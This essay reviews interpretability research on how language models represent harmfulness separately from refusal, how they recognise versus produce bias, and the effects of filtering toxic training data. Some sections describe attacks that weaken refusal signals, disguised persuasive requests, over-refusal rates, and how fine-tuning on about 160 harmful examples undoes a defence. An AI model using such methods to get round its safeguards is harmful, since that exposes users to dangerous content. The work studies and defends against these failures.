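In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used activations instead of pruning to ask whether a model that refuses a request also represents it as harmful.

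Chatbot software adds fixed markers after a user's message to show where the message ends and the answer should begin. Zhao and colleagues recorded a model's activations at the end of the message and at the last marker. At each position, they computed one average for harmful requests the model refused and another for harmless requests it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for each mistake, meaning a harmful request the model answered or a harmless one it refused.

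At the end of the message, harmful requests that the model went on to answer grouped with other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it went on to refuse grouped with other harmless ones. At the last marker, these mistakes grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse. So a model may represent a request for a tirade as harmful and write the tirade anyway, or represent a question about racism as harmless and still refuse it.

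The researchers took the difference between averages to find a harmfulness direction at the end of the message and a refusal direction at the last marker. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the directions do different things.

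Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a test in which the harmfulness and refusal directions should have different effects. They described a request to the model, such as one from a user who wants to make a cake, and asked whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". It normally answered "No" about the cake, but adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the cake were dangerous. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". When the question was about a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

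This is good evidence that the directions differ and that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't affect judgement, because a model might also say "No" when it refuses. In the bomb example, adding the refusal direction also changed "Certainly" to "No", though the model is unlikely to have decided that bombs are safe. Zhao and colleagues think the refusal direction simply triggers words that express refusal. They agreed that this may be shallower than a decision to decline when a reader raised the problem in the comments on the forum version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*.

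They also found that the harmfulness direction varies across risk categories, while the refusal direction is more consistent. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful writing relies on weights shared across categories. Recognition may therefore be more specialised by category than refusal or harmful writing, and a model that recognises malware requests well might not recognise hate speech as well.

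### Do other models show the same separation?

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) extended the work to newer models, with mixed results. In OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were again nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.16. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements. It also reversed 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's at first, but none in a stricter test that compared it with a random direction of the same strength, so the causal evidence is better for Qwen than for Llama.

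Refusal and moral judgement also seem to overlap more in Llama than in some other models. When Reblitz-Richardson removed Llama's refusal direction, the model's accuracy on moral judgements fell from 75% to about 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3-7B lowered its accuracy only from 75% to 73%. This fits the pruning results, in which Llama's ability to recognise harm was hard to isolate.

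To find out what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests that led to opposite moral judgements and swapped parts of their activations. In OLMo, swapping only the part that represents moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but 24% of the effect on refusal, though with 42 pairs this gap could be due to chance. OLMo's refusals depended mainly on a narrower signal of harm. In Llama, the figures were 79% and 85%, so its refusals seem to draw on moral content much more broadly.

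Reblitz-Richardson also used the copies of OLMo from different stages of training to see when each representation appeared. The directions for moral content had already formed in the base model. Later training rotated them by about 40 degrees, after which they stayed the same. The refusal direction had only a faint precursor in the base model (cosine 0.155). At least in this model, training on ordinary text produced most of the understanding of moral content, and later training produced most of the refusal.

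### Where harm is read and refusal written

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) locates the detection of harm in a multilingual model's middle layers and the writing of refusals in its later ones. Harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart at layer 9, but the difference was fairly weak even there. The change in activations that came with a refusal was small in the early layers and about 37 times as large by layer 18. This change was nearly at right angles to the harmfulness direction in every layer. The harmfulness directions for English and several Indian languages were very similar (cosines of about 0.90), so the model seems to recognise harm in much the same way across these languages.

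Ganguli and Moraffah propose a similar order of events in their causal mediation study. They used pairs of requests that differ by a word or two, such as instructions for making a bomb and for making a book. While a model processed the harmful request, they replaced the activations of one component with those from the harmless request. They then measured how far this moved the model's prediction of the next word towards its prediction for the harmless request:

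indirect effect = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_swapped − P_harmless|,

where each P is the set of probabilities for all possible next words, and the bars mean adding up the absolute differences. Suppose a model begins its answer to the harmful request with "Sorry" 80% of the time and "Sure" 20% of the time, and its answer to the harmless one with "Sorry" 10% and "Sure" 90%. The distance is 0.7 + 0.7, or 1.4. If the swap changes the probabilities to 40% and 60%, the remaining distance is 0.6 and the indirect effect is 0.8.

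Across six small models, the effect was close to zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the last layer. It came mostly from the blocks that transform each word's activation, not from the attention blocks that move information between words. Ganguli and Moraffah infer that early layers detect whether a request is harmful and that late layers prepare a response along with a signal of harm. They hypothesise that a few neurons in the last layer act as a gate that allows or stops the response.

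The evidence for it is weak. A request about a bomb and a request about a book differ in topic as well as in harm. Late layers are close to the output, so replacing them would probably shift the next word towards the other topic even if neither request were harmful. Pairs of harmless requests on different topics would have been a useful control. In the one pair the researchers examined word by word, the most likely next word after the harmful request was "calor", which doesn't begin a refusal or an answer. Four of the six models were base models, yet the last layer behaved the same way in all six, so the pattern may have little to do with safety training. A defence that steered the late layers improved protection by only about 4%.

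A last-layer gate also conflicts with Orgad and colleagues' finding that intervening on a few layers around the middle or somewhat later is enough to disable refusal. The studies agree more on the order, in which the model recognises harm before settling on its reply, than on the exact layers.

### Is the signal about harm or about wording?

All the work on directions assumes that the harmfulness signal reflects harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) questions this assumption for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The paper's probes were over 98% accurate on test requests from the same collections as the training requests. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, accuracy was between 0% and 43%, which means the probes classified most of those requests as harmless.

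Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful part of each request but kept its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When the researchers rephrased the same requests, accuracy rose to 83–100%. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar datasets. The probes had evidently learned a good deal about phrasing and alarming words.

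These are failures of the probes, not necessarily of the models. Each probe learned from only one harmful and one harmless collection. If one contains questions and the other commands, a probe can score almost perfectly by learning that difference, even if the activations also contain better information about harm.

Training probes on more varied data helps. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 collections and tested each probe on one left out of its training. They measured how often a probe ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. On two of the harder collections, probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored about 80%, and about 90% when the researchers added an instruction asking the model to classify the request. The instruction worked equally well when the classes were called "A" and "B", so the improvement did not come from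 naming harm. David and Fomin, who work for the security company Zenity, do not claim that their probes detect true harmfulness.

This criticism applies less to Zhao and colleagues' evidence because it doesn't rest on classification alone. Adding their direction made a model say that a cake could cause harm, which should not happen if the direction represented only phrasing. But Llama failed Reblitz-Richardson's stricter test, which shows that steering results can be fragile too.

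### Reading the harmfulness signal directly

If a model's activations often mark a request as harmful even when the model fails to refuse it, a developer could use those activations to detect harmful requests instead of relying on the model to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a filter called Latent Guard that does this. It compares the activation at the end of the user's message with those from harmful and harmless requests. If the activation is closer to the harmful ones, the software can block the answer even if the model would not have refused.

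Latent Guard did about as well overall as Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained specifically to detect unsafe requests, and much better on harmful requests that use persuasion to get past refusal. With Qwen2 as the underlying model, it identified 75% of these, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Persuasion changes the wording of a request but not its aim, so this is some evidence that the signal reflects more than phrasing. Latent Guard was also good at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, so it could reduce over-refusal.

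Retraining a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal. A company that lets its customers retrain a model could therefore keep using a filter based on that signal after the model had stopped refusing. The filter wouldn't help once someone had downloaded the weights, because they could run the model without it.

Latent Guard needs little extra computation because it uses activations the model already computes, but only people with access to those activations can run it. It missed a quarter of the persuasive requests. Because it checks only the request, it also can't detect stereotypes that the model adds to a story when the request was harmless.

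### Training recognition and refusal to move together

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to close the gap inside the model. They first examined how different kinds of disguised request affect the two signals in Llama-3.1-8B. One kind weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, another weakened the harmfulness signal, and a third weakened both. In the first two cases, the harmfulness signal responded strongly to the model's own text once it had started to answer, but too late to lead to a refusal.

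They also found that the separation depends on the layer. In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions were fairly similar around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers, so a single cosine for a whole model, such as the 0.1 for Llama 2, can be misleading.

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, trains a small set of added weights so that both signals become strong for harmful requests and neither does for harmless ones. For a harmful request, the training minimises

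max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refuse),

where p_harm and p_refuse are the cosines between the model's activations and the two directions, and m is the strength that both should reach. Suppose m is 0.5. If a request has a harmfulness signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal. For a harmless request, the penalty is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_refuse), which pushes both signals down to zero or below. The method applies the same penalties to the first 32 words or word pieces of the model's answer. It also trains the model on examples of refusals and penalises it for answering harmless requests differently from before.

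Chua and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on refusal and compared HARC with ordinary training on the same examples of refusals and harmless answers:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Over-refusal, two test sets | General ability (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% and 7.4% | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training | 15.7% | 23.9% and 27.5% | 0.647 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% and 8.1% | 0.670 |
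| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% and 9.4% | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training | 25.7% | 33.9% and 40.9% | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% and 4.2% | 0.717 |

HARC cut successful attacks by more than three-quarters in both models without making them less capable, and over-refusal mostly fell. One rival method reduced successful attacks on Qwen to 1.9%, but the model then refused every acceptable request in both over-refusal tests. Results were similar in larger models. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, three of the four kinds of attack succeeded less than 1% of the time.

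The comparison doesn't show how much of this comes from linking the two signals. Ordinary training lacked the penalty for answering harmless requests differently, and that alone could explain much of the difference in over-refusal. The formula also pushes each signal in the right direction separately, without comparing the two, and Chua and colleagues rely on this to make them move together. The directions became more similar in the layers they trained, which suggests the approach at least partly worked.

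HARC can only strengthen recognition that already exists. It reduced the success rate of the attack that had weakened both signals only from 35% to 29% against Llama and from about 42% to 34% against Qwen. The models barely recognised these requests as harmful, so the training had little to strengthen. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat HARC.

The method also leaves the model able to write harmful text. Training on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo the protection. Chua and colleagues think that making only a small change to the model helps preserve its general ability but also makes the change easier to reverse. As with pruning, this matters less when people can reach the chatbot only through a company's website. There, a model that more reliably recognises requests for a tirade, and refuses every request it recognises, is safer even if it can still write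 tirades just as well.

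## Do recognising bias and producing bias share representations?

A chatbot can refuse a request for a racist tirade, but it can also produce bias when the request is harmless. For example, it may make every surgeon a man and every nurse a woman in a bedtime story set in a hospital. The model can avoid this bias only if it has no such tendency, or if it recognises the bias and corrects it while writing. The pruning experiments partly separated writing harmful text from recognising it, but they used openly harmful requests, so they don't show whether the same separation holds for bias in response to harmless ones.

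### Labelling a text, judging one's own and noticing a group

Researchers use "recognising bias" for several different abilities. Labelling means classifying someone else's text as biased or unbiased. Self-diagnosis means doing the same for the model's own output. Group recognition, a more basic ability, means representing that a word or name refers to a particular race, gender or nationality, whether or not the model classifies anything as biased. A model might label a sexist joke correctly but fail to detect the same attitude in a story it wrote. It might also represent a name as more common among Black Americans without evaluating whether that information should affect a hiring decision.

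A test of biased writing can accidentally measure whether a model recognises bias. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) had four models assign regional groups to debate roles, including an expert from the "stereotyped region". In debates about terrorism, the models gave this role to Arabs more than 89% of the time in languages with plenty of training text, compared with 20% for random assignment. A model could do this just by knowing which stereotype the label refers to. The paper argues against this reading because the models also wrote harmful justifications and chose different groups in different languages. The justifications are stronger evidence than the variation, since a model that only recognised stereotypes might also find different ones in different languages. Repeating the test with neutral labels would help to show whether the models were doing more than recognising stereotypes,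 but the paper leaves that to future work.

### Asking a model about its own output

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, introduced the idea that a language model can detect bias in what it writes. They showed a model a text, asked whether it contained, for example, a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

P(threat) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

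If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.03 and "No" 0.01, the result is 0.75, although the model would most likely have written something else. The formula therefore works even for base models.

Schick and colleagues used test texts generated by GPT-2 models. For each of six attributes, including toxicity, threats and identity attacks, they took the 10,000 texts that Perspective API scored highest and the 10,000 it scored lowest. The smallest GPT-2 model did no better than chance. The largest was right 72.7% of the time on average, and the largest T5 model 87.3%. None of these models had received safety training, so a model can evidently learn something about what counts as abusive from ordinary text prediction.

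The figures come from texts at the two extremes, which are easier to classify than those in between, and the "correct" answers were another program's scores. T5 was judging GPT-2's writing, so its result is about labelling rather than self-diagnosis. Deleting just the words "Question:" and "Answer:" greatly reduced accuracy in almost every model, so a low score can mean that the model did not understand the task. Larger models were better at self-diagnosis, but they are better at most things, so this correlation doesn't show that recognising and producing abuse use the same representations.

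### Turning the description of a bias against it

Schick and colleagues then used a model's knowledge of bias to change what it wrote. Their method, self-debiasing, requires no retraining. The model first computes the probability of every possible next word in the usual way. It then does so again with an added sentence announcing that the text contains, say, hateful language. The announcement makes hateful words more likely, and the difference identifies them:

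Δ(w) = P(w | text) − P(w | announcement and text).

If Δ is negative, the method multiplies the word's normal probability by e^(λΔ), where λ sets the strength of the correction. Otherwise, it leaves the probability unchanged. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the announcement raises an insult's probability from 0.05 to 0.15, so Δ is −0.10. With λ = 10, the factor is e^(−1), or about 0.37, which lowers the insult's probability from 0.05 to about 0.018 before rescaling. A harmless word that the announcement makes less likely keeps its normal probability until rescaling, which raises it slightly.

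Self-debiasing finds the words to avoid by making the model more inclined to write them, so it relies on the model's ability to produce biased text. It never uses the model's answer to a yes-or-no question. If it works as intended, it would have nothing to compare with the normal output of a model that could not write hateful text. Schick and colleagues suspected that one of their models, RoBERTa, benefited most from self-debiasing because its training data contained more biased text.

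They tested the largest GPT-2 model on 1,225 passages that tend to make models write toxic text. Averaged over the six attributes, the share of continuations that Perspective API flagged fell from 39.4% to 28.8% with λ = 10 and to 17.6% with λ = 100. The weaker setting barely affected the model's predictions of ordinary text, while the stronger one made them noticeably worse. Human raters flagged far fewer continuations than Perspective API did, but the share they flagged also fell by about half at the stronger setting, from 25.2% to 12.7%.

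Self-debiasing had a smaller effect on stereotypes. CrowS-Pairs is a collection of nearly identical sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical, and a model with no preference would choose that sentence 50% of the time. Self-debiasing lowered RoBERTa's preference for the stereotypical sentence from 65.5% to 58.8%, and lowered the preference of two other models by 3 to 4 points. For sexual orientation, however, the preference for stereotypes rose in all three models. In some of those pairs, both sentences are hostile, one to gay people and one to straight people, so penalising hostility would not clearly favour either one.

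### Does the method work in reverse?

If self-debiasing works because the model understands the description of a bias, reversing the description should reverse the effect. An announcement that the text is polite would raise the probability of polite words, the method would suppress them, and the output should become ruder. Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023), in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, ran this check on GPT-2 Large with λ = 100:

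| Description used in the announcement | Output with undesired attributes, average |
|---|---|
| None (self-debiasing switched off) | 22.2% |
| Original, such as rude or hateful language | 9.7% |
| Reversed, such as polite or respectful language | 13.0% |
| Random letters | 15.8% |
| Blank | 19.0% |

The reversed description reduced toxicity by almost three-quarters as much as the original, and random letters reduced it by about half as much. The original description's meaning therefore probably made some difference, but much of the reduction did not depend on the model's representation of rudeness.

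The formula may explain why. Δ is a difference between two probabilities, so it can be large only for words that are fairly likely in at least one of the two cases. Almost any announcement changes the probabilities of likely words, and the method penalises every word whose probability rises. With λ = 100, a rise of only 0.02 multiplies a word's probability by about 0.14. Models tend to continue the test passages with toxic text, so many of the likely words were toxic. Penalising likely words more or less at random would therefore lower toxicity too.

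Morabito and colleagues also tried a simpler method, putting an instruction to be polite, respectful and kind before the text. With a GPT-3 model, this reduced undesired output from 11.9% to 7.2%, and the opposite instruction raised it to 32.6%. The same method failed the reversal test with GPT-2. It seems GPT-3 acted on the meaning of the description and GPT-2 mostly couldn't. This is causal evidence that a description of bad behaviour can increase or reduce a model's undesired output, but it doesn't show that the model detected bias in its own output and then corrected it.

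### Less explicit bias, more implicit bias

The best-known evidence that recognition affects biased output comes from *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a study of race. The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts about three stereotypes, which associate Black people with negative traits, guilt and weapons. The explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for instance, black is related to a revolver and white is not. The implicit prompts asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". The researchers matched the two kinds of prompt in length, word order and content, and varied that order to cancel out any preference for position.

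They gave the prompts to the base and chat versions of Llama 3 70B. The chat version had been through instruction and safety training. An unbiased model should agree with none of the explicit stereotypes and match the stereotype in half of its implicit pairings. After training, biased answers to the explicit prompts fell from 49.6% to 8.13%, but biased pairings on the implicit prompts rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. A developer who checked only the explicit answers would have thought the training had nearly eliminated the bias.

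However, the chat version had learned to follow instructions as well as being trained for safety. A base model that only partly understands a pairing task will make some pairings roughly at random, which pulls its score towards 50%. Part of the rise to 91.4% could come from the chat version doing the task more consistently, even if the underlying association hadn't changed.

### Race or colour?

Sun and colleagues propose that the chat model no longer represents race when the wording is ambiguous. If the model processes "black" as a colour, it detects nothing sensitive in the prompt, and whatever normally restrains biased answers stays inactive.

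They looked for this inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. First, they recorded its activations for "black" and "white" in the pairing prompts. They then gave the model a separate question, which asked whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour, and replaced the placeholder's activation with a recorded one. If the recorded activation represented a colour, the answer "color" should become more likely. They summarised the result as

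race-blindness score = change in P(color) − change in P(race),

averaged over the layers from which they took the activations. If the replacement raises the probability of "color" by 0.15 and lowers that of "race" by 0.04, the score is 0.19. A positive score means that the model represents the word more as a colour, and a negative score more as a race.

| Words in the pairing prompt | Chat version | Base version |
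|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", with no further context | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names associated with Black or white people | −0.345 | −0.038 |

In the chat version, the ambiguous words "black" and "white" gave almost the same score as words that the prompt described as colours. In the base version, both meanings were about equally available. The chat version could still represent race, as the names show, but it did not do so for "black" and "white" unless the context indicated race.

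To test whether this affects the answers, the researchers restored the racial meaning by recording the activations of "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserting them into the pairing prompts. Biased pairings by the 8B chat model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Inserting the activations worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18, presumably because the words' meaning was already fixed by then.

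Changing the activations changed the answers, which is causal evidence that the model's representation of the words affects how it pairs them. The experiment does not show that the racial meaning switched on a safeguard, because it did not measure any safeguard directly. Inserting activations from an unrelated phrase would be a useful control, since any replacement might make the model's usual pairing less likely.

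Sun and colleagues also trained the 8B model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as racial. When they changed only the early layers, biased pairings fell to about 42%, slightly below the neutral 50%. Agreement with explicit stereotypes also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5%, so making the model more aware of race did not make it more openly racist. But at least some of the example answers described workplace discrimination, so the model may have learned to discuss racial inequality whenever these words came up, rather than just learning what they refer to.

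The 61.1% is also a problem for the overall argument, because the 8B model agreed with most explicit stereotypes while the 70B model rejected nearly all of them. The researchers measured the contrast between explicit and implicit bias in the 70B model but did most of their causal work in the 8B model, which did not have the same contrast.

### Is it racial bias at all?

If the trained model interprets "black" and "white" as colours, its pairings may reflect colour symbolism, as in "blacklist", "black mark" and "white lie", rather than beliefs about people. Even the association with weapons could come from the colour of guns. On this view, training changed which meaning the model used, and the colour meaning already had negative associations.

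Two of Sun and colleagues' own results fit this explanation well. When the prompts described the words as colours, the 70B chat model made the stereotypical pairing 93.6% of the time, almost as often as in the ambiguous case. The figure was lowest when the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, which made it clearest that they were about Black people. It was then 38.5%, a mild bias in the opposite direction.

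The replacement experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Restoring the racial meaning would reduce biased pairings whether it activated a safeguard or just moved the model away from colour symbolism. Sun and colleagues answer that they judge bias from the point of view of the people who encounter it, so an association counts if someone could reasonably understand it as racial. That is a fair way to define harm, because a reader who sees "black" paired with "guilty" may be hurt whatever the model's activations represent. But the claim that training strengthened the model's negative associations with Black people is a different and stronger one, and the results for names are evidence against it.

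It is safer to conclude only that training can change whether a model detects that a social group is involved, and that this can change its output without changing how it answers direct questions about prejudice. Gender would be a good subject for a follow-up, because "man" and "woman" don't have a second meaning that could account for the results.

### Where stereotypes are located

If stereotypes depended on a few identifiable components, researchers could disable those components and check whether the model still recognised bias. An early study, *The Birth of Bias* (Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022), suggested this might work. The researchers trained a small model of an older type on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and saved copies during training. The model came to store most of its information about gender in a single number in each word's representation. A classifier that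 used only this number could tell words such as "son" and "daughter" apart about 90% of the time, compared with 93% when it used all the numbers. The researchers argue that a model must represent gender before it can be biased about it. In their model, the two developed largely together, and bias about occupations grew fastest while the representation of gender was still forming.

Bias is harder to locate in modern language models. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) looked for the connections between components of GPT-2 and Llama-2 that mattered for gender and nationality bias. They replaced a nationality or a profession with a neutral word and estimated how much each connection contributed to the resulting change in the model's predictions. The important connections were concentrated in certain layers, but those for gender and nationality hardly overlapped. For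 nationality, adding "As expected" to the beginning of a sentence made a mostly different set of connections important. Further training on Shakespeare also changed the set, although the model remained as biased as before. A map of the connections involved in nationality bias may therefore apply only to one sentence pattern in one version of a model.

Disrupting these connections usually reduced bias, but sometimes made the model much worse at other tasks. In GPT-2 Small, bias on one nationality pattern fell by 36%, but scores for judging grammar and for identifying names in text each fell by 20% or more. In Llama-2, bias on a different nationality pattern fell by 35% with almost no loss on either task. Chandna and colleagues did not test whether the models could still recognise bias.

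D'Souza's thesis, *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), comes closer to comparing recognition with production. D'Souza trained a classifier to distinguish stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences using a model's activations, and it was 80% accurate for Llama 3.2 1B. Zeroing the most informative neurons, about 5% of the total, reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. However, disabling the top-ranked neurons in the model itself barely changed how often it assigned the stereotypical sentence a higher probability, from 58.2% of cases to 57.7%.

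The classifier was an outside program, and the experiment did not test the model's own ability to judge a sentence, so it does not show that recognition and production are separate. A newly trained classifier might also have found the same information in other neurons. In GPT-2, a classifier that used only the initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them, was 73% accurate, about as good as the one that used the later activations. Much of what it detected could have been the difference between words such as "dirty" and "clean". The result is still a reason not to assume that the neurons from which a stereotype is easiest to read are the ones that produce it.

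### Removing a stereotype but keeping the group

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested group recognition more directly, asking whether Gemma-2-9B could lose its stereotypes about professions and still tell which group a name is associated with. They split the model's activations into many simpler components, called features, and set selected ones to zero.

They measured stereotyping by how unevenly the model assigned groups to professions:

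KL = Σ P(group) × ln(P(group) / R(group)),

where P is the model's distribution and R is an even split. If the model calls 90% of nurses female, KL is about 0.37. At 70% it is about 0.08, and at 50% it is zero.

Disabling the features that most influenced how the model matched names to races reduced racial stereotyping by 34.2% and name recognition by only 2.1%. Disabling another set, which tended to be active with particular races in the profession task, reduced name recognition by 14.5% and hardly changed stereotyping. For gender, the best intervention reduced stereotyping by 6.1% and slightly improved name recognition.

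The racial results look something like a double dissociation, because stereotyping and group recognition could each be impaired while the other stayed nearly intact. They are also causal, since the researchers disabled the features and measured the effects. But the effects varied widely around the average, with stereotyping falling for engineers and sheriffs but rising for janitors and carpenters. A third way of choosing features could increase racial stereotyping by more than 95%. Shan and Mueller conclude overall that the mechanisms are independent, but they also describe race bias as deeply entangled with group recognition.

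Matching a name to a race is different from recognising that a text is biased. A model could still match names to races without recognising that it is unfair to assume a janitor's race. The experiment shows that a developer may be able to weaken a stereotype without making the model unable to recognise the group, which is encouraging given Sun and colleagues' results. It doesn't show whether the model could still explain what is wrong with the stereotype.

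### Can bias remain inside a model that gives unbiased answers?

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for differences in models' activations that don't show up in the output. They computed a direction for expertise from statements by experts, such as that they had studied a subject for years, and statements by beginners. They then sent three models questions about 20 professions, added a remark about the user's gender, race, income or education, and measured how far the activation lay along that direction.

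The scores mostly varied in sensible ways. Adults scored higher than children, and people who named a relevant profession scored higher than those who named an unrelated one. But the scores also varied with attributes that should not matter. The smallest model, for example, gave higher scores to white and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users. Another model gave high scores to low-income, Black and Hispanic users, so the pattern did not always match the familiar stereotype. The evidence on race and gender is somewhat uncertain, because the paper's text describes such differences while the caption to its main results says that none were significant. The complexity of the models' answers varied much less than the scores and differed noticeably only by income.

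In a second task, the models decided whether to hire candidates for an information technology job. The researchers changed only the names on 111 résumés. Internal expertise scores differed between groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. Steering along the expertise direction had a large effect on hiring rates. The smallest model hired 49.6% of candidates normally, 74.6% when the researchers strengthened the signal and 24.8% when they weakened it.

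These experiments show that changing the stated group can change the internal score, and that changing the internal score can change the decision. They don't show that the small differences between groups are large enough to change any real decision, because steering changes the score much more than a name does. Llama-3-8B also hired 95.3% of candidates without steering, which left little room for a difference to appear. The candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, so the direction can't be the main factor in its hiring decisions. Fuentes and Mueller are right that a model can pass a behavioural test and still have internal bias, but an internal difference is only a risk until it affects somebody.

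Similar gaps can appear in models that process images. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that, when given ambiguous pictures of some occupations, such as babysitting, models had female associations internally but wrote about a man. The output was more skewed towards men than the internal representation, so an internal association doesn't always appear in the answer.

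### Does step-by-step reasoning remove gender bias?

A model that writes out its reasoning might identify a stereotype before answering. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tested this with five open models and four sets of multiple-choice questions about gender. Each question gave too little information to answer, so the correct choice was always some version of "cannot be determined".

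Reasoning made some models more accurate on bias tests and others less accurate. On BBQ, Llama-3-8B chose the correct answer 43% of the time without reasoning and 76% with it. On StereoSet, Qwen2.5-32B fell from 78% to 69% with reasoning. Some of the improvement may have come from the models' familiarity with the tests. Openly biased statements appeared in the written reasoning only on the one question set released after all the models' training data had been collected.

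The researchers then looked inside three of the Qwen models. Certain attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on, gave more weight to the stereotypical option when the model was about to choose it. When the model chose "cannot be determined", the same heads weighted the options about equally. Classifiers trained on the models' activations could usually predict which type of answer a model would give, with or without reasoning. Pearman and colleagues conclude that gender bias remains in the models and that reasoning only hides it.

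The classifiers don't quite show that the model holds a hidden stereotype when it abstains, because they were predicting the answer it actually gave, including "cannot be determined". When a classifier correctly predicts an abstention, it shows that the activations contain information about the decision to abstain, which is not the same as a hidden stereotype. To find one, researchers would have to take only the cases where the model abstained and test whether its activations still leaned towards the stereotypical option. Fuentes and Mueller's comparison comes closer, because it found internal differences where decisions did not differ. The researchers who trained the classifiers also acknowledge that overlap between training and test data may have made them look too accurate. Both the attention patterns and the classifiers are correlational evidence, since nobody changed the heads or activations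 to see whether the answers would change.

### An experiment that seems to be missing

No published study appears to have separately damaged a model's ability to recognise bias and its ability to produce it, measuring both abilities each time. The causal experiments mostly change how a model represents a group or a person and then measure biased output. The evidence about recognising bias, including self-diagnosis and classifiers, is almost entirely correlational.

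The experiment would need separate tests of production and recognition for the same stereotypes. To test production, the researchers could ask the model to continue stories, pair words and choose between job candidates, without mentioning bias. To test recognition, they could ask it to pick the more biased of two texts, including some it had written. This is better than asking for a "yes" or "no", because a damaged model may stop saying "yes" even if it still recognises bias. The researchers would then use one set of examples to find the weights that favour stereotypical continuations over equally fluent alternatives, and another to find the weights behind correct judgements. They would disable each set of weights in a separate copy of the model, and disable matching random weights in further copies.

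Suppose the intact model prefers the stereotypical continuation 80% of the time and identifies the more biased text 90% of the time, where 50% means no preference on the production test and pure guessing on the recognition test. These would be three possible results:

| Result | Production weights disabled | Recognition weights disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanisms | Production 55%, recognition 88% | Production 79%, recognition 60% |
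| Shared mechanism | Production 55%, recognition 62% | Production 58%, recognition 60% |
| Recognition restrains production | Production 55%, recognition 88% | Production 92%, recognition 60% |

Sun and colleagues' explanation predicts something like the last row, in which a model that can no longer recognise bias becomes more biased. If it is right, a developer who removed a model's knowledge of prejudice to make it fairer would instead make it less fair.

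The researchers would also have to test whether each copy can still recognise groups. A model that can no longer recognise which names are usually women's would stop favouring men for engineering jobs only because it couldn't distinguish them from women. The connections behind a bias can also change with the wording of a sentence or a little further training, so the researchers would need to repeat the tests with new wordings and new kinds of bias before concluding anything about models in general.

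## Does toxic text in the training data help or hurt?

If the ability to write hateful text undermines refusal, a model that has never read any should refuse most reliably. Developers can test this by filtering, which means deleting unwanted text from the data before training. In terms of Wolf and colleagues' theorem, they are trying to remove the ill-behaved component instead of making it rarer.

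Many developers filter toxic text out of their training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes deleting harmful and sexual material from the training text and adding safety training afterwards. Filtering might make a model less able to write harmful text, but it might also make the model worse at recognising when to refuse.

### What early filters removed

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) filtered toxic text out of C4, a large collection of web pages, and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on what remained. They deleted every document that Perspective API scored above a chosen toxicity threshold, and the strictest threshold left 61% of the data. The more they deleted, the less toxic text the models wrote, but the models also became worse at identifying toxic text, even after extra training on that task.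 Performance on unrelated questions also fell, by 2.7% on average at the strictest threshold.

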